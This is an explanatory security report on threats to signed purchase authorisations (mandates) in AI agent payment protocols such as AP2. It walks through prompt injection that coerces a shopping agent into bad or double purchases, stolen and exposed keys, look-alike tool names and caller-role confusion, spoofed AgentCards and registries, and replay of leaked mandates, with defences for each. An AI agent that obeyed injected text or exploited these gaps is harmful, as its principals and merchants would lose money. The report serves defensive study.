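# Mandate Spoofing and Agent Coercion: Threat Models for Signed Purchase Authorisations in AI Agent Payments

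## How a signed purchase authorisation works

A shopping agent is an AI program, built around a large language model, that finds products, assembles a checkout and pays on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Shops and payment firms want proof that the principal has authorised the spending. One form of proof is a mandate, a signed, tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy or pay. Attackers can get around this protection in two broad ways: they can get a shop or payment firm to accept a mandate that lacks the authority it appears to carry, or they can manipulate the agent so that a genuine mandate describes a purchase the principal never wanted.

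### What card payments take for granted

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the reference text for a scheme that Google launched in 2025, existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. That person has chosen the item and seen the price, and provides evidence that the cardholder was present by entering card details or approving a prompt from the bank. The documentation traces authentication, authorisation and liability to this direct involvement.

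Software agents break this arrangement because an agent's having a stored card number is no evidence that the cardholder asked for this item, at this price, from this shop. The agent may also have misread the request or made up a product detail. According to AP2, there is no settled answer to whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network then bears the loss.

The card industry has identified a similar problem. EMVCo (2025), the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for card payments, described agents as new actors that can start a transaction without the consumer's direct involvement. The following September, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for establishing that a consumer delegated authority to an agent. It focuses on permissions that last over time, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, and proposes shared "Intent Services"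 where payment firms could register and look up what a consumer has authorised. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, the framework is still a technical consultation, and no firm has to adopt it yet.

### AP2 and its five roles

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025, with backing from more than 60 merchants and financial institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). Version 0.1 dealt mainly with purchases that the user approves when paying. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, which also announced the protocol's transfer to that standards body, presented purchases made in the user's absence as the main addition. In its example, an agent buys limited-run tickets the moment they go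 on sale.

AP2 works as a security layer inside a separate commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues, cart updates and the messages between agent and shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles.

| Role | What it does | What it must check | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the checkout, presents the mandates | That it does not reuse a mandate while an earlier use is pending | Expected |
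| Trusted surface | Displays a mandate to the user, takes approval, creates the signed mandate | That the user has consented | Forbidden |
| Merchant | Supplies and signs the checkout, completes the order | The Checkout Mandate | Allowed |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods, releases a payment token | The Payment Mandate | Allowed |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | That the payment credential belongs to this checkout | Allowed |

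A verifier is any party that must check a mandate before acting on it: the merchant, the credential provider, the payment processor and, for card payments, the card network. Merchants and credential providers may let a language model handle their conversations, but the checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

One company may fill several roles. The maker of the shopping agent can build the trusted surface into its own app, and a merchant can act as its own payment processor. The company then takes on the duties of every role it fills. A purchase that involves five roles may therefore pass through only two or three companies, and compromising one company can defeat several checks at once.

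### Signatures and hashes

A digital signer has two keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer runs the message and the private key through a formula to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If somebody later changes $45 to $450, the check fails. A signature is therefore good evidence that a particular key produced it and that the content hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show whether the signer read the content, understood it or was tricked into signing.

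A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find two documents that share a hash. Hashes allow one signed document to refer to another. If a mandate contains the hash of a shop's checkout, the signature on the mandate also covers the checkout, even for a reader who never sees what was in the cart. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 0.2, assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures or produce two documents with the same hash, and studies attacks that don't require breaking the cryptography.

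AP2's mandates use a format called SD-JWT. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed package of structured text, and SD stands for selective disclosure. The signer replaces some fields with hashes, and the holder later reveals only the fields that a given reader needs. If a user has approved five shops, the agent can show each shop only that shop's entry. The signer adds a random value, called a salt, to each hidden field before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out the field's contents by hashing every likely answer and comparing the results with the hash in the mandate.

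The checkout raises the same worry, because payment firms see a hash of the cart and someone with the shop's catalogue might guess the contents from it. AP2 relies on the randomness in the merchant's signature to prevent this. Some signature schemes, such as Ed25519, produce the same signature every time they sign the same data, so a merchant using one would have to add a salt to the checkout.

### Buying a camera with the user present

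Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most $50, and stays at the screen.

The agent browses, chooses a $45 camera and builds a cart with the merchant. The merchant writes out the checkout (the item, quantity, total and merchant's name), signs it with its own key and sends it back. This signed offer, called `checkout_jwt` in AP2, commits the merchant, but nobody has agreed to buy anything yet. The agent then fetches the user's payment options from the credential provider and picks a card.

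Next the agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent has authority to make this purchase. The Payment Mandate shows the parties handling the payment that the agent has authority to pay for this checkout. It specifies the payee, the amount of $45 and the card. Both are closed mandates, because each concerns one finished checkout. The agent cannot sign them here, so it passes the drafts to the trusted surface. The user reads them there and approves with a fingerprint or some other proof of identity, and the trusted surface signs them with the user's key.

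In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, who checks it and creates a payment token, in some cases after sharing the mandate with the card network. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. The merchant payment processor opens the Payment Mandate inside the token and confirms that it belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant each issue a signed receipt. The receipts and mandates can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

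These records don't include the $50 limit. The user saw the $45 price and approved it. If the agent had put a $70 camera in the cart, the only safeguard would have been the user noticing. According to AP2, when the user approves the finished checkout, an ordinary web checkout between the trusted surface and the merchant could often do the same job. Mandates are mostly useful when the user is no longer present.

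### Buying a camera with the user absent

If the user wants the agent to wait overnight for a price drop, there is no checkout to approve yet. The agent therefore drafts open mandates, which set limits, called constraints, in advance. The open Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable cameras by product identifier, a quantity of one, and the merchants the agent may use. The open Payment Mandate sets the spending limit at $50, written as 5000 because the field counts in US cents. It can also list allowed payees, and it includes a hash of the open Checkout Mandate to link the two.

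(The unit deserves care. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet a short example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Two programmers who followed different lines of that page would build verifiers that disagree by a factor of a hundred.)

Both open mandates also name the agent key, the only key valid for closing them. The user reads and approves the limits on the trusted surface, which signs the mandates, and then the user leaves. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. Its sample mandates last an hour. A mandate for an overnight wait would have to last longer, which would give a thief more time to exploit it.

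The camera's price drops to $45 at three in the morning. The agent builds the cart and the merchant signs the checkout, as before. This time the agent creates the closed Checkout and Payment Mandates without the user and signs both with the agent key. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates together. It checks the user's signature on the open mandate and the agent's signature on the closed one, and checks whether a $45 payment to this merchant falls within the constraints. The merchant runs the matching checks on the two Checkout Mandates, and the payment processor again confirms that the payment and checkout belong together.

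A verifier that finds a constraint it does not recognise must treat that constraint as failed. The verifier can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished checkout directly, which makes the purchase a user-present one.

No single verifier has to check the whole instruction. The constraints defined in AP2's Checkout Mandate cover merchants and items but not price, although implementers may add their own types. The Payment Mandate has an amount and a payee but no list of goods. So the merchant confirms that the item is one of the approved cameras, and the credential provider confirms that $45 is less than $50 without learning what the money buys. This split helps privacy, but it also means that "one camera for at most $50" holds only if both the merchant and the credential provider carry out their checks.

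AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models for how verifiers come to trust the user's signature, and in the second a company signs on the user's behalf. Under the user credential model, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential that works with many agents, and verifiers rely on that issuer to guarantee the trusted surface. Under the trusted agent provider model, the company that supplies the agent runs the trusted surface and signs with its own key once the user has consented. This is simpler to set up, but the user holds no key, and every verifier has to decide whether to trust each provider. The provider must also keep the agent away from the signing key, since an agent that could use it freely could write its own permissions.

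### The four bindings

Each record's signature identifies the key that approved it, but doesn't link the record to the others in the same purchase. AP2 uses four fields to link them and prevent a thief from moving a valid record from one purchase to another.

| Field | Where it sits | What it holds | What it blocks in the camera purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout_hash` | Closed Checkout Mandate | Hash of the merchant-signed checkout | Using approval of the $45 camera for a different cart |
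| `transaction_id` | Closed Payment Mandate | The same hash | Using the $45 payment approval to pay for a different checkout |
| `sd_hash` | Closed mandate made under an open one | Hash of that open mandate | Presenting the closed mandate under another open mandate, say one with a $500 limit |
| `cnf` | Open mandate | The agent's public key | A thief closing a stolen open mandate with some other key |

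The `checkout_hash` and `transaction_id` fields share a value that links the goods to the payment. In AP2's worked example, the purchase of a $199 pair of sneakers, the same string appears in both mandates. The merchant must recompute the hash from the latest version of the checkout, and the payment processor must verify that the payment credential matches that checkout and no other. If they skip these checks, the shared value offers no protection.

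The `cnf` (short for "confirmation") field in the open mandate holds the agent's public key, which a verifier uses to check the signature on the closed mandate. By signing the open mandate, the user also approves that key. Security therefore depends heavily on who controls the agent's signing key, which need not be the language model. In a design described in AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the model can only request a signature, and deterministic code inspects the closed mandate before signing it.

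All four fields identify the purchase, permission or agent a mandate belongs to, but they don't show how often it has been used. AP2 limits reuse with a separate rule that forbids the agent from presenting a second closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. A user who wants repeat purchases can sign a constraint that allows them, with a total budget.

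### The older names

Published studies of AP2 use two sets of names. Version 0.1 had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Aviv and colleagues cite two analyses of that version, one on prompt injection and one on replay, and both predate the current vocabulary.

In AP2 0.1, the Intent Mandate recorded what an agent was allowed to buy in the user's absence. Its nearest equivalent in 0.2 is the open Checkout Mandate, though the limits on payment are now in the open Payment Mandate. The Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of a particular cart and corresponds to the closed Checkout Mandate. However, AP2's guide for UCP users equates the Cart Mandate with the merchant's signed offer, before any approval by the user, so readers of an older study may need to check whose signature it means. The Payment Mandate appears in both versions but has a different function in each.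 In 0.1 it mainly alerted card networks and issuers that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In 0.2 it authorises the payment, and the credential provider must check it before releasing anything.

The Intent Mandate also differed from its successor in substance. A sample in AP2's *A2A extension* contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", with the lists of merchants and products left empty. Deterministic code cannot test whether shoes are "cool". The constraints in version 0.2 use identifiers and numbers, which code can compare, but the agent has to translate "a camera" into a list of product identifiers.

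### Every agent as a potential attacker

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can be in a product description, a review or a message from a merchant's agent. This can work because a language model receives instructions and other content in the same form. AP2 does not try to solve this problem. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and so classes every language model and every agent, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker.

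This is why no language model may run the trusted surface, why verifiers must run their checks in deterministic code, and why the agent's software must prevent its own model from tampering with receipts. If a malicious web page takes over the agent in the camera example, the agent still cannot raise $50 to $500, because altering the open mandate would invalidate the user's signature and the credential provider would refuse the payment.

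The agent can still choose badly within the limits. If a prompt-injected agent picks a poor or malicious product, AP2 relies on the merchant's signature on the offer and on constraints that keep the worst case "strictly bounded". For the camera, that bound is $50. The claim is fair for a single purchase under tight constraints that verifiers enforce. It is weaker in general, because the untrusted agent also drafts the mandate that the user signs, and AP2's format makes constraints optional. An open mandate with a high maximum and a long list of merchants is as valid as a narrow one, but it allows a larger loss.

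### Spoofing, replay and coercion

Mandate spoofing means making a verifier accept a mandate as authorised by someone who did not authorise it. For example, a criminal might steal an agent provider's signing key and issue a mandate to buy a camera in a customer's name. Spoofing breaks the link between a signature and the person whose authority it represents. Aviv and colleagues call the guarantee of this link signer attribution, which requires that each mandate be attributable to its signing key and that the verifier establish the key's right to act in that role. The verifier can be wrong about who authorised a mandate even when its signature is cryptographically valid.

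Replay means reusing a genuine mandate or using it in a context it wasn't signed for. A merchant who charges the $45 twice on one Payment Mandate is replaying it, and so is a thief who attaches that mandate to a different $45 cart. The verifier still identifies the signer correctly, but replay breaks the guarantee that an approval counts only for the intended purchase and only as often as the user allowed. Aviv and colleagues divide this guarantee into two requirements, that mandates stay bound to their checkout and that each closed mandate authorise execution only once.

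Agent coercion means causing an agent to act against its principal through instructions, false data or persuasion. Prompt injection is one method, but a false specification or fake reviews can also work, even if they contain no hidden instructions. Suppose the user has approved several cameras, and a planted description leads the agent to select the worst of them, at $49, as the best match. The user signed the open mandate, the agent closed it with its key, the hashes agree and $49 is under the $50 limit, so every verifier accepts. No field in a mandate measures the gap between what it records and what the principal wanted. Aviv and colleagues set out eight security requirements for AP2, including faithful display on the trusted surface and enforcement of constraints, and they state that enforcement does not assume the constraints match the user's intent.

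Attackers can also combine coercion with replay. They can use prompt injection to make an agent close one open mandate for two different cameras, which AP2 lists as a double spend. The duty to avoid signing overlapping mandates falls on what AP2 calls the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which a language model runs and an injection can take over. AP2 suggests having deterministic code inspect each closed mandate before signing, but only as one way to implement the safeguard. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject the overlapping mandates but do not have to.

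## Forging authority through stolen keys, false identities and confused roles

A mandate can have a valid signature even though the person it names approved nothing. Aviv and colleagues put stolen, weak and exposed keys in one group of threats because in each case the signature proves only that somebody used the key.

IETF's *APS* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, requires verifiers to report possession of a key and the key's authority as separate results. When an agent signs its own identity document, the signature shows that the agent holds the private key, but not that the key has authority to act for the agent named in the document. An attacker can steal a key that already has authority, but an impostor without a stolen key can succeed only if the verifier confirms possession and assumes authority.

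### Breaking the signature scheme

The examples in AP2's documentation use signatures on an elliptic curve known as P-256. The private key is a whole number of up to 256 binary digits. A computer derives the public key by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself as many times as the private key specifies, using shortcuts that make this almost instant. Working out the private key from the public key requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The best publicly known method for ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps, which is far beyond any existing machine.

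*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) studies three systems through which agents trade and pay, including AP2's sample code, but excludes attacks that break the cryptography. A large enough quantum computer would make signatures easier to forge, though the danger is greater for signatures that firms keep for years as evidence than for a mandate that expires within an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists forged signatures in its threat model for AP2, but criminals have easier ways to obtain a valid one.

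### Stolen, guessable and exposed keys

What a thief gains depends on whose key it is.

| Stolen key | What the thief can sign | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| User's key | Open and closed mandates in that user's name | Checks outside the mandate, such as the bank's own fraud rules |
| Agent provider's key, where the provider signs for its users | Mandates in the name of any of its customers | The same outside checks, until verifiers stop trusting the provider |
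| Agent key | Closed mandates under any open mandate that names it | The constraints and expiry time of that open mandate |
| Merchant's key | Checkouts and checkout receipts in the shop's name | A user or agent still has to authorise the purchase |
| Credential provider's or processor's key | Payment tokens or receipts | Checks by the other firms handling the payment |

Malware could copy the agent key from the machine that is waiting for the camera's price to drop. The thief would also need the open mandate that names this key, because verifiers require both, but the agent has to keep both within reach to do its job. With both, the thief can buy an approved camera for up to $50. That is of little use unless the thief runs one of the approved shops or the mandate doesn't restrict who receives the money. With the user's key, however, the thief could write a new open mandate that has a $5,000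 limit and names a new agent key.

An attacker can work out a weak private key without stealing it. If a faulty program picks its private keys from only a million possibilities, an attacker can generate all million key pairs and look for a matching public key. Anyone who receives an open mandate has the agent's public key and can make this comparison. Aviv and colleagues also warn that, in some set-ups, software creates a key in ordinary memory before moving it into a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. Malware that copies the key during this short gap keeps a working copy permanently.

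An attacker can also gain access with secrets that are not used to sign mandates. Shopping agents and merchants often reach their functions through a tool server, which usually uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and identifies its clients by a password-like credential. If a developer leaves that credential in published code, a stranger can connect as the operator's own client.

Louck found several leaks of this sort in working software. CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents, put each agent's secret in the web address the agent used to connect, and logged those addresses by default. Louck recovered a secret from the logs 138 milliseconds after a session began and used it to enter the session. Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents, saved its identity and wallet keys unencrypted in a file with default permissions, where another program on the same machine could read them.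 The debug logs in AP2's samples exposed signed mandates. A leaked mandate is less dangerous than a leaked key, but an attacker may still be able to use it if the credential provider doesn't check who is presenting it.

Malware can hijack the approval screen without stealing the key, so that the user unknowingly signs a mandate hidden behind a decoy.

### Keys accepted for the wrong party

A verifier usually connects a key to its owner through a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular party. The signer's own key may be certified by another signer, and so on up to a root that the verifier already trusts. This depends on the verifier having a list of trusted roots and checking certificates against it.

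The Python version of AP2's sample credential provider could fail at this point. According to Louck, when the file of trusted roots is missing, the program creates an empty list, and it checks the certificate chain only if the list isn't empty. It therefore accepts a mandate signed under a certificate that the attacker created. The signature is mathematically valid, but nothing ties it to a user or an approved agent provider. The Go version does not have this fault.

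Louck demonstrated the fault by analysing the code, not by attacking a live payment service. It was one of 14 weaknesses that Louck reported in the AP2 samples, and Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities declined the reports. A company that builds its own verifier won't necessarily have these weaknesses. But configuration files are often missing in new deployments, and a verifier that stops when its roots are missing is much safer than one that continues.

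An agent key gets its authority from an open mandate that the shopping agent itself drafts, not from a certificate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the mandate to name the key but describes no step in which the trusted surface establishes which agent holds the matching private key. A compromised agent could insert an attacker's public key. The user would see a familiar camera, a $50 limit and perhaps a string of random characters, and couldn't tell that approving the mandate would let the attacker close it. Aviv and colleagues call this an agent key of unanchored provenance. The trusted surface can prevent this by obtaining the key from a source that the language model can't alter, or by requiring proof that a known agent holds the private key.

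A key meant for one role can also be used in another. A marketplace might keep the keys of its merchants and payment processors in one directory. If a verifier looks up a key by its identifier and confirms the signature without checking what the key is for, a merchant could sign a payment receipt with its own key and pass it off as the processor's. Aviv and colleagues also list a subtler version, in which several smaller agents work within a single shopping agent and the key on the closed mandate may not show which of them decided to buy.

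### Impostors met before any mandate exists

An agent has to find a shop before it can build a checkout, and an attacker who interferes at this stage doesn't need anybody's key. AP2 deployments can use Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for messages between agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes an AgentCard, a file that lists its abilities, web address and login method.

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) describes an attacker who sets up a server with an AgentCard that copies a trusted company's name, logo or address, then lures agents there, for instance by corrupting the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Huang and Habler rate the attack's likelihood as medium and its impact as potentially very high. Aviv and colleagues add that the A2A specification leaves AgentCards unsigned, so an attacker can alter a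 genuine card at its source, in transit or in a stored copy.

In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, an attacker on the path between the agent and the shop answers before the shop does, sending a card that points to the attacker's own merchant endpoint. The card must also quote a standard web address to declare that the endpoint supports AP2. The attacker's version replaces the letter "l" in "protocol" with the digit "1", and a shopping agent that matches the address loosely accepts it. The fake endpoint supports only AP2 0.1, so the purchase goes ahead without the protections against reuse that version 0.2 introduced. All later signature checks still pass. An agent would stop the attack if it required either an exact match with a stored address or a signed card, and abandoned the purchase otherwise.

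Agents find one another through registries, so a registry that returns false addresses can misdirect many agents at once. Louck set up a false copy of the Almanac, Fetch.ai's registry, and pointed the genuine uAgents software at it. The software requested one agent's address and received the attacker's. It then sent a payment message there, including a dummy payment credential, without checking that the address belonged to the intended agent. A real attacker would first need to divert traffic meant for the registry, a step Louck assumed but did not attempt.

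Payments can be misdirected in the same way. When CoralOS hires an agent on another server, it requests a wallet address from that server and trusts the reply. In Louck's test, a rogue server returned an attacker's address, and the CoralOS code passed it on as the beneficiary of the payment. The test showed that the software accepts the wrong payee, but it stopped before any money was transferred.

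An open mandate gives some protection against a fake shop if the user approved a list of payees, because the credential provider should refuse to pay any merchant not on it, however convincing that merchant's card was. Without such a list, the fake shop can sign a checkout with its own key, and the mandates will bind correctly to it because the bindings link an approval to whichever merchant made the offer.

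### The look-alike tool and the confused credential provider

Aviv and colleagues, mostly at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, also demonstrated an attack by a merchant with legitimate access to the system. A camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. The shopping agents, the merchants' agents and the credential provider all reach their tools through one shared layer. The competitor runs one of the tool servers on that layer, as merchants on such a platform ordinarily might.

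In the threat that Aviv and colleagues number T-29, a platform's shopping agents request prices with a tool named `checkout.quote`, and a competitor registers one named `checkout.quote_v2`. The agents search every connected server for a matching name, and nothing reserves the name for one server, so some requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct prices, so nobody notices anything wrong, but each request gives it the identifiers of a live transaction and its cart, the amounts, and a reference to the credential provider in use.

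The competitor then exploits caller-role confusion (T-15) by calling functions that only the credential provider's side should use, attaching one of the transaction identifiers it has collected. The credential provider decides whether to answer based on the connection the call arrived on. Merchant connections are normal on this platform, and the call doesn't state the caller's role in a form the credential provider can verify, so it answers.

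The competitor gains little from either the look-alike tool or the role confusion alone. The tool provides information but no power to act on it, and the role confusion gives access to restricted functions that have nothing valuable to act on without a live transaction identifier. Because the platform signs every call in its own name, its records do not show which server answered the price request or which merchant called the credential provider.

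The shopping agent blocks the look-alike server by fixing each tool name to one server at the start of the session and rejecting any other server that offers the same name. Every call also carries a signature over the caller's identity, its AP2 role and the transaction identifier. The credential provider uses this signature to decide whether to allow the call, which prevents the role confusion. Aviv and colleagues also recommend a separate permission token for each caller and transaction. Fixing tool names or checking signatures would be enough to break this particular chain, but a platform needs both because an attacker may learn transaction identifiers from a log or find a restricted function that does not require them.

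Encrypting the connection wouldn't have helped, because the competitor's connection was genuine and secure throughout. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects a message in transit and can identify the machine at the other end, but it carries no information about what an agent may do or who delegated the task. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed security protocol for agents, describes TLS as providing "transport, not identity semantics".

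Aviv and colleagues ran the demonstration on a test system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. AP2 requires the credential provider to check a Payment Mandate before it releases anything, and they don't explain how the competitor satisfied that check. One possible explanation comes from Louck's examination of the Python sample, whose credential provider confirms that the caller has presented a valid mandate, but not that the caller is entitled to use it. Anyone with a copy of somebody else's mandate could obtain a payment credential, and the sample's debug logs might contain such a copy.

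Louck disagrees with Aviv and colleagues about where the fault lies. Aviv and colleagues trace it to AP2, which puts role identity in signed records but not in tool calls. Louck attributes it to the programmers of the Python sample, since the Go sample checks callers against a list. The specification partly supports both views. It makes the credential provider responsible for verifying that the agent may access the payment credential, so the Python sample falls short of a stated duty. But AP2 leaves the messages between roles to other protocols, and two teams working from the same text built different checks.

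Louck found even weaker protection on the merchant's side of the Python sample, where the five tools, from searching the inventory to completing a checkout, had no authentication. This was the only AP2 finding that Louck also tested on a running server, which responded to an unidentified client.

### What a signed web request proves

Shops want to identify agents so that they can admit shopping agents and keep out malicious bots. Until recently they relied on a visitor's network address and the program name the visitor supplied, both of which an attacker can fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the agent instead signs its web requests, and the site verifies the signature with a public key from a directory.

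Visa (2025) built its Trusted Agent Protocol on this idea and launched it on 14 October 2025 with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same idea. An agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key. The agent then signs each request to a shop and adds a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying.

Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare can check these requests for the shop. Cloudflare looks up the key, confirms that the signature is within its validity period and rejects any request whose nonce, a single-use value, has appeared recently. It also checks the tag, then reconstructs the signed text and verifies the signature. The sample request is valid for an hour. Its signature covers the shop's domain and the page address, so a fake shop can't collect a signed request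 and forward it to a real one. However, a signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers, so a shop that receives an order this way needs either a signature that also covers the order's contents or a mandate that covers them.

A successful check is good evidence that the holder of a registered agent's key recently made this request to this shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* similarly describes the result as a request that is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code, goes further and states that the merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act".

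The agent's signature cannot establish that permission by itself, because it does not come from the user. Visa's launch announcement describes data that agents can add about their intent, whether the customer already has an account, and payment. This data helps a shop recognise a customer, but it is not a set of limits signed by that customer. The shop relies on Visa's vetting of the agent and on the agent's report of what its user wants. A shopping agent controlled by an injected instruction would still sign its requests correctly and pass every check.

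Even the identity is less specific than it sounds. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), Web Bot Auth authenticates the platform that runs the agent, and that platform may serve many users. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. The check also gives the agent no assurance that the shop is genuine.

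A signed request helps a shop decide whether to deal with an agent, while a mandate can show what a user authorised that agent to buy. A shop that accepts a registered identity in place of a mandate is again trusting whoever controls the agent's key.

### Protecting keys and limiting their use

The most direct defence against key theft is to have a phone's security chip or a hardware security module create the key and never release it, so malware can't copy it. Malware on the same machine may still be able to get the hardware to sign things, so the device also needs a component that controls which requests get signed. The trusted surface does this for a user's key, and deterministic code outside the model can do it for an agent key.

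Scoping keys to roles takes little effort by comparison. Each company uses a separate key for each role, and verifiers keep a separate list of acceptable keys for each kind of record. Verifiers will then reject a payment receipt signed with a stolen merchant key. The separation fails if a company stores all its keys on one server, since an intruder would take them together.

For tool calls, Louck built a filter called PCAT that sits between agents and commerce services. It rejects calls to sensitive functions unless the caller presents an identity token from an approved list. In Louck's tests, it blocked both the unauthenticated checkout call and the role-confused credential call, and allowed all 10,000 harmless requests. The attacks came from the same study as the defence, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an opponent who knows it and adapts. Anyone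 who copies a fixed token can also use it for any transaction, which makes it weaker than the signature Aviv and colleagues propose, which is valid for only one transaction identifier.

PCAT also requires registries to sign their replies, which stops an impostor who only diverts traffic but not one who has the registry's key. Louck suggests that both the publisher and the registry sign each entry, or that registries record entries in a public log where others can spot a false one. Huang and Habler make a similar proposal for AgentCards.

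Once a key is stolen, someone has to revoke it and verifiers have to learn that it was revoked. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen agent key, which becomes useless once the open mandates that name it expire. They don't help with a stolen user key, because the thief can sign new mandates with new dates. IETF's *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), another draft, distinguishes proof that a message is new from proof that its authority is current. A nonce provides only the first, so a new request doesn't show that the key is still valid.

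Verifiers often fail to catch revoked or outdated credentials. Louck found that neither of AP2's sample versions checked whether a payment token had been revoked. Cloudflare caches agents' public keys, so a revoked key could keep working until the cache is refreshed. PCAT rejected a revoked identity and an outdated key in testing, but only when it could look up the caller's current record. Without that lookup service, it logs the request and lets it through.

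## Replaying or redirecting a genuine mandate

An attacker who can't sign a mandate may still be able to use one that someone else has signed. Protecting keys doesn't prevent this, because the signature is genuine and the signer was authorised to give it. There are four ways to misuse such a mandate, and AP2 0.2 handles some of them much better than others.

| Misuse | In the camera purchase | What stops it in AP2 0.2 |
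|---|---|---|
| Sending the same mandate twice | The merchant charges $45 again on one Payment Mandate | No binding. A verifier has to remember what it has accepted |
| Taking a mandate to another merchant or task | A thief attaches the Payment Mandate to another shop's $45 cart | `transaction_id` and `checkout_hash`, plus `sd_hash` if the thief swaps the open mandate |
| Copying a mandate from a log | A contractor finds the mandates in a debug file | `cnf` for an open mandate. A closed one still works for its own checkout |
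| Closing one open mandate several times | The agent buys three cameras under a $50 limit | No binding. AP2 relies on the agent to wait |

### Sending the same mandate twice

Many repeat submissions are accidental. A shopping agent sends a Payment Mandate, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the software sends it again. A dishonest merchant can also resubmit a mandate deliberately to charge a customer twice. AP2's bindings detect neither case, because they compare one record with another, and a second copy of a mandate contains the same hashes as the first.

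A verifier can recognise a copied mandate only if it keeps a record of earlier ones. The sample closed mandates in AP2's documentation include a nonce, which exposes a repeat if the verifier chose the nonce for this request or keeps a list of those already used. AP2's verification rules mention neither step. To check the chain of signatures, the rules rely on a format described in *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), which requires a check of the transaction data in the last link only "if required by policy". In AP2's example of a user approving a purchase in a wallet, the nonce comes from the agent's request, so the merchant has no expected value to compare it with.

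Checking the `transaction_id` is a simpler test. Each checkout has its own hash, so a credential provider or payment processor that receives the same value twice can treat the second request as a repeat and return the original result instead of paying again. An honest shop also has some protection, since its order system should show that it has already completed the sale, but that record doesn't help when the shop itself repeats the charge.

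Time limits help only partly. The expiry field on a closed mandate is optional, and a mandate that the user signed directly has no open mandate above it to expire. Aviv and colleagues identify a related threat, T-37, in which a stale receipt can settle a lapsed authorisation because AP2 doesn't tie the receipt to the period in which its mandate was valid.

### Taking a mandate to another shop or task

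AP2 0.2 protects best against this kind of misuse. Another shop's cart may have the same $45 price, but it has a different hash, so a verifier that compares `transaction_id` or `checkout_hash` should refuse the mandate.

A subtler attack moves authority between two tasks. Suppose the user has also asked the agent to find a laptop for at most $500. A compromised agent could try to combine the camera's Checkout Mandate, which has no price limit, with the laptop's Payment Mandate to pay $500 for a $45 camera. AP2 prevents this with `payment.reference`, a constraint whose hash links an open Payment Mandate to its own open Checkout Mandate.

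Only some of the verifiers can check this constraint. In AP2's example flow, the credential provider receives the Payment Mandates but not the Checkout Mandates, so it has nothing to compare the reference with. The merchant sends the hash of the open Checkout Mandate to the payment processor, which makes the comparison. By then the credential provider has already released a payment token, and only the processor's check can stop a payment with a mismatched pair.

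Mixing mandates is easier when the agent uses one key for every task. Oliver warns that a malicious agent may be able to mismatch parts of a chain if the user's mandates reuse a key and the verifier doesn't check the links in both directions. If each open mandate had its own agent key, a closed mandate for the camera would fail under the laptop's open mandate even if the verifier didn't compare `sd_hash`.

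### Copying a mandate from a log

Companies log a lot of traffic to find faults, and the logs often go to people and systems outside payments. Louck found that AP2's sample code wrote signed mandates to its debug logs.

An open mandate from such a log is of little use without the agent key, which is needed to close it. A closed mandate already has its final signature, and AP2's rules don't require whoever presents it to prove possession of a key again. A thief can therefore present it before the real agent does, or present it a second time. The bindings still tie it to its own checkout, so the thief can't order different goods or redirect the money. The thief's main target is the payment token, which a careless credential provider might release to them.

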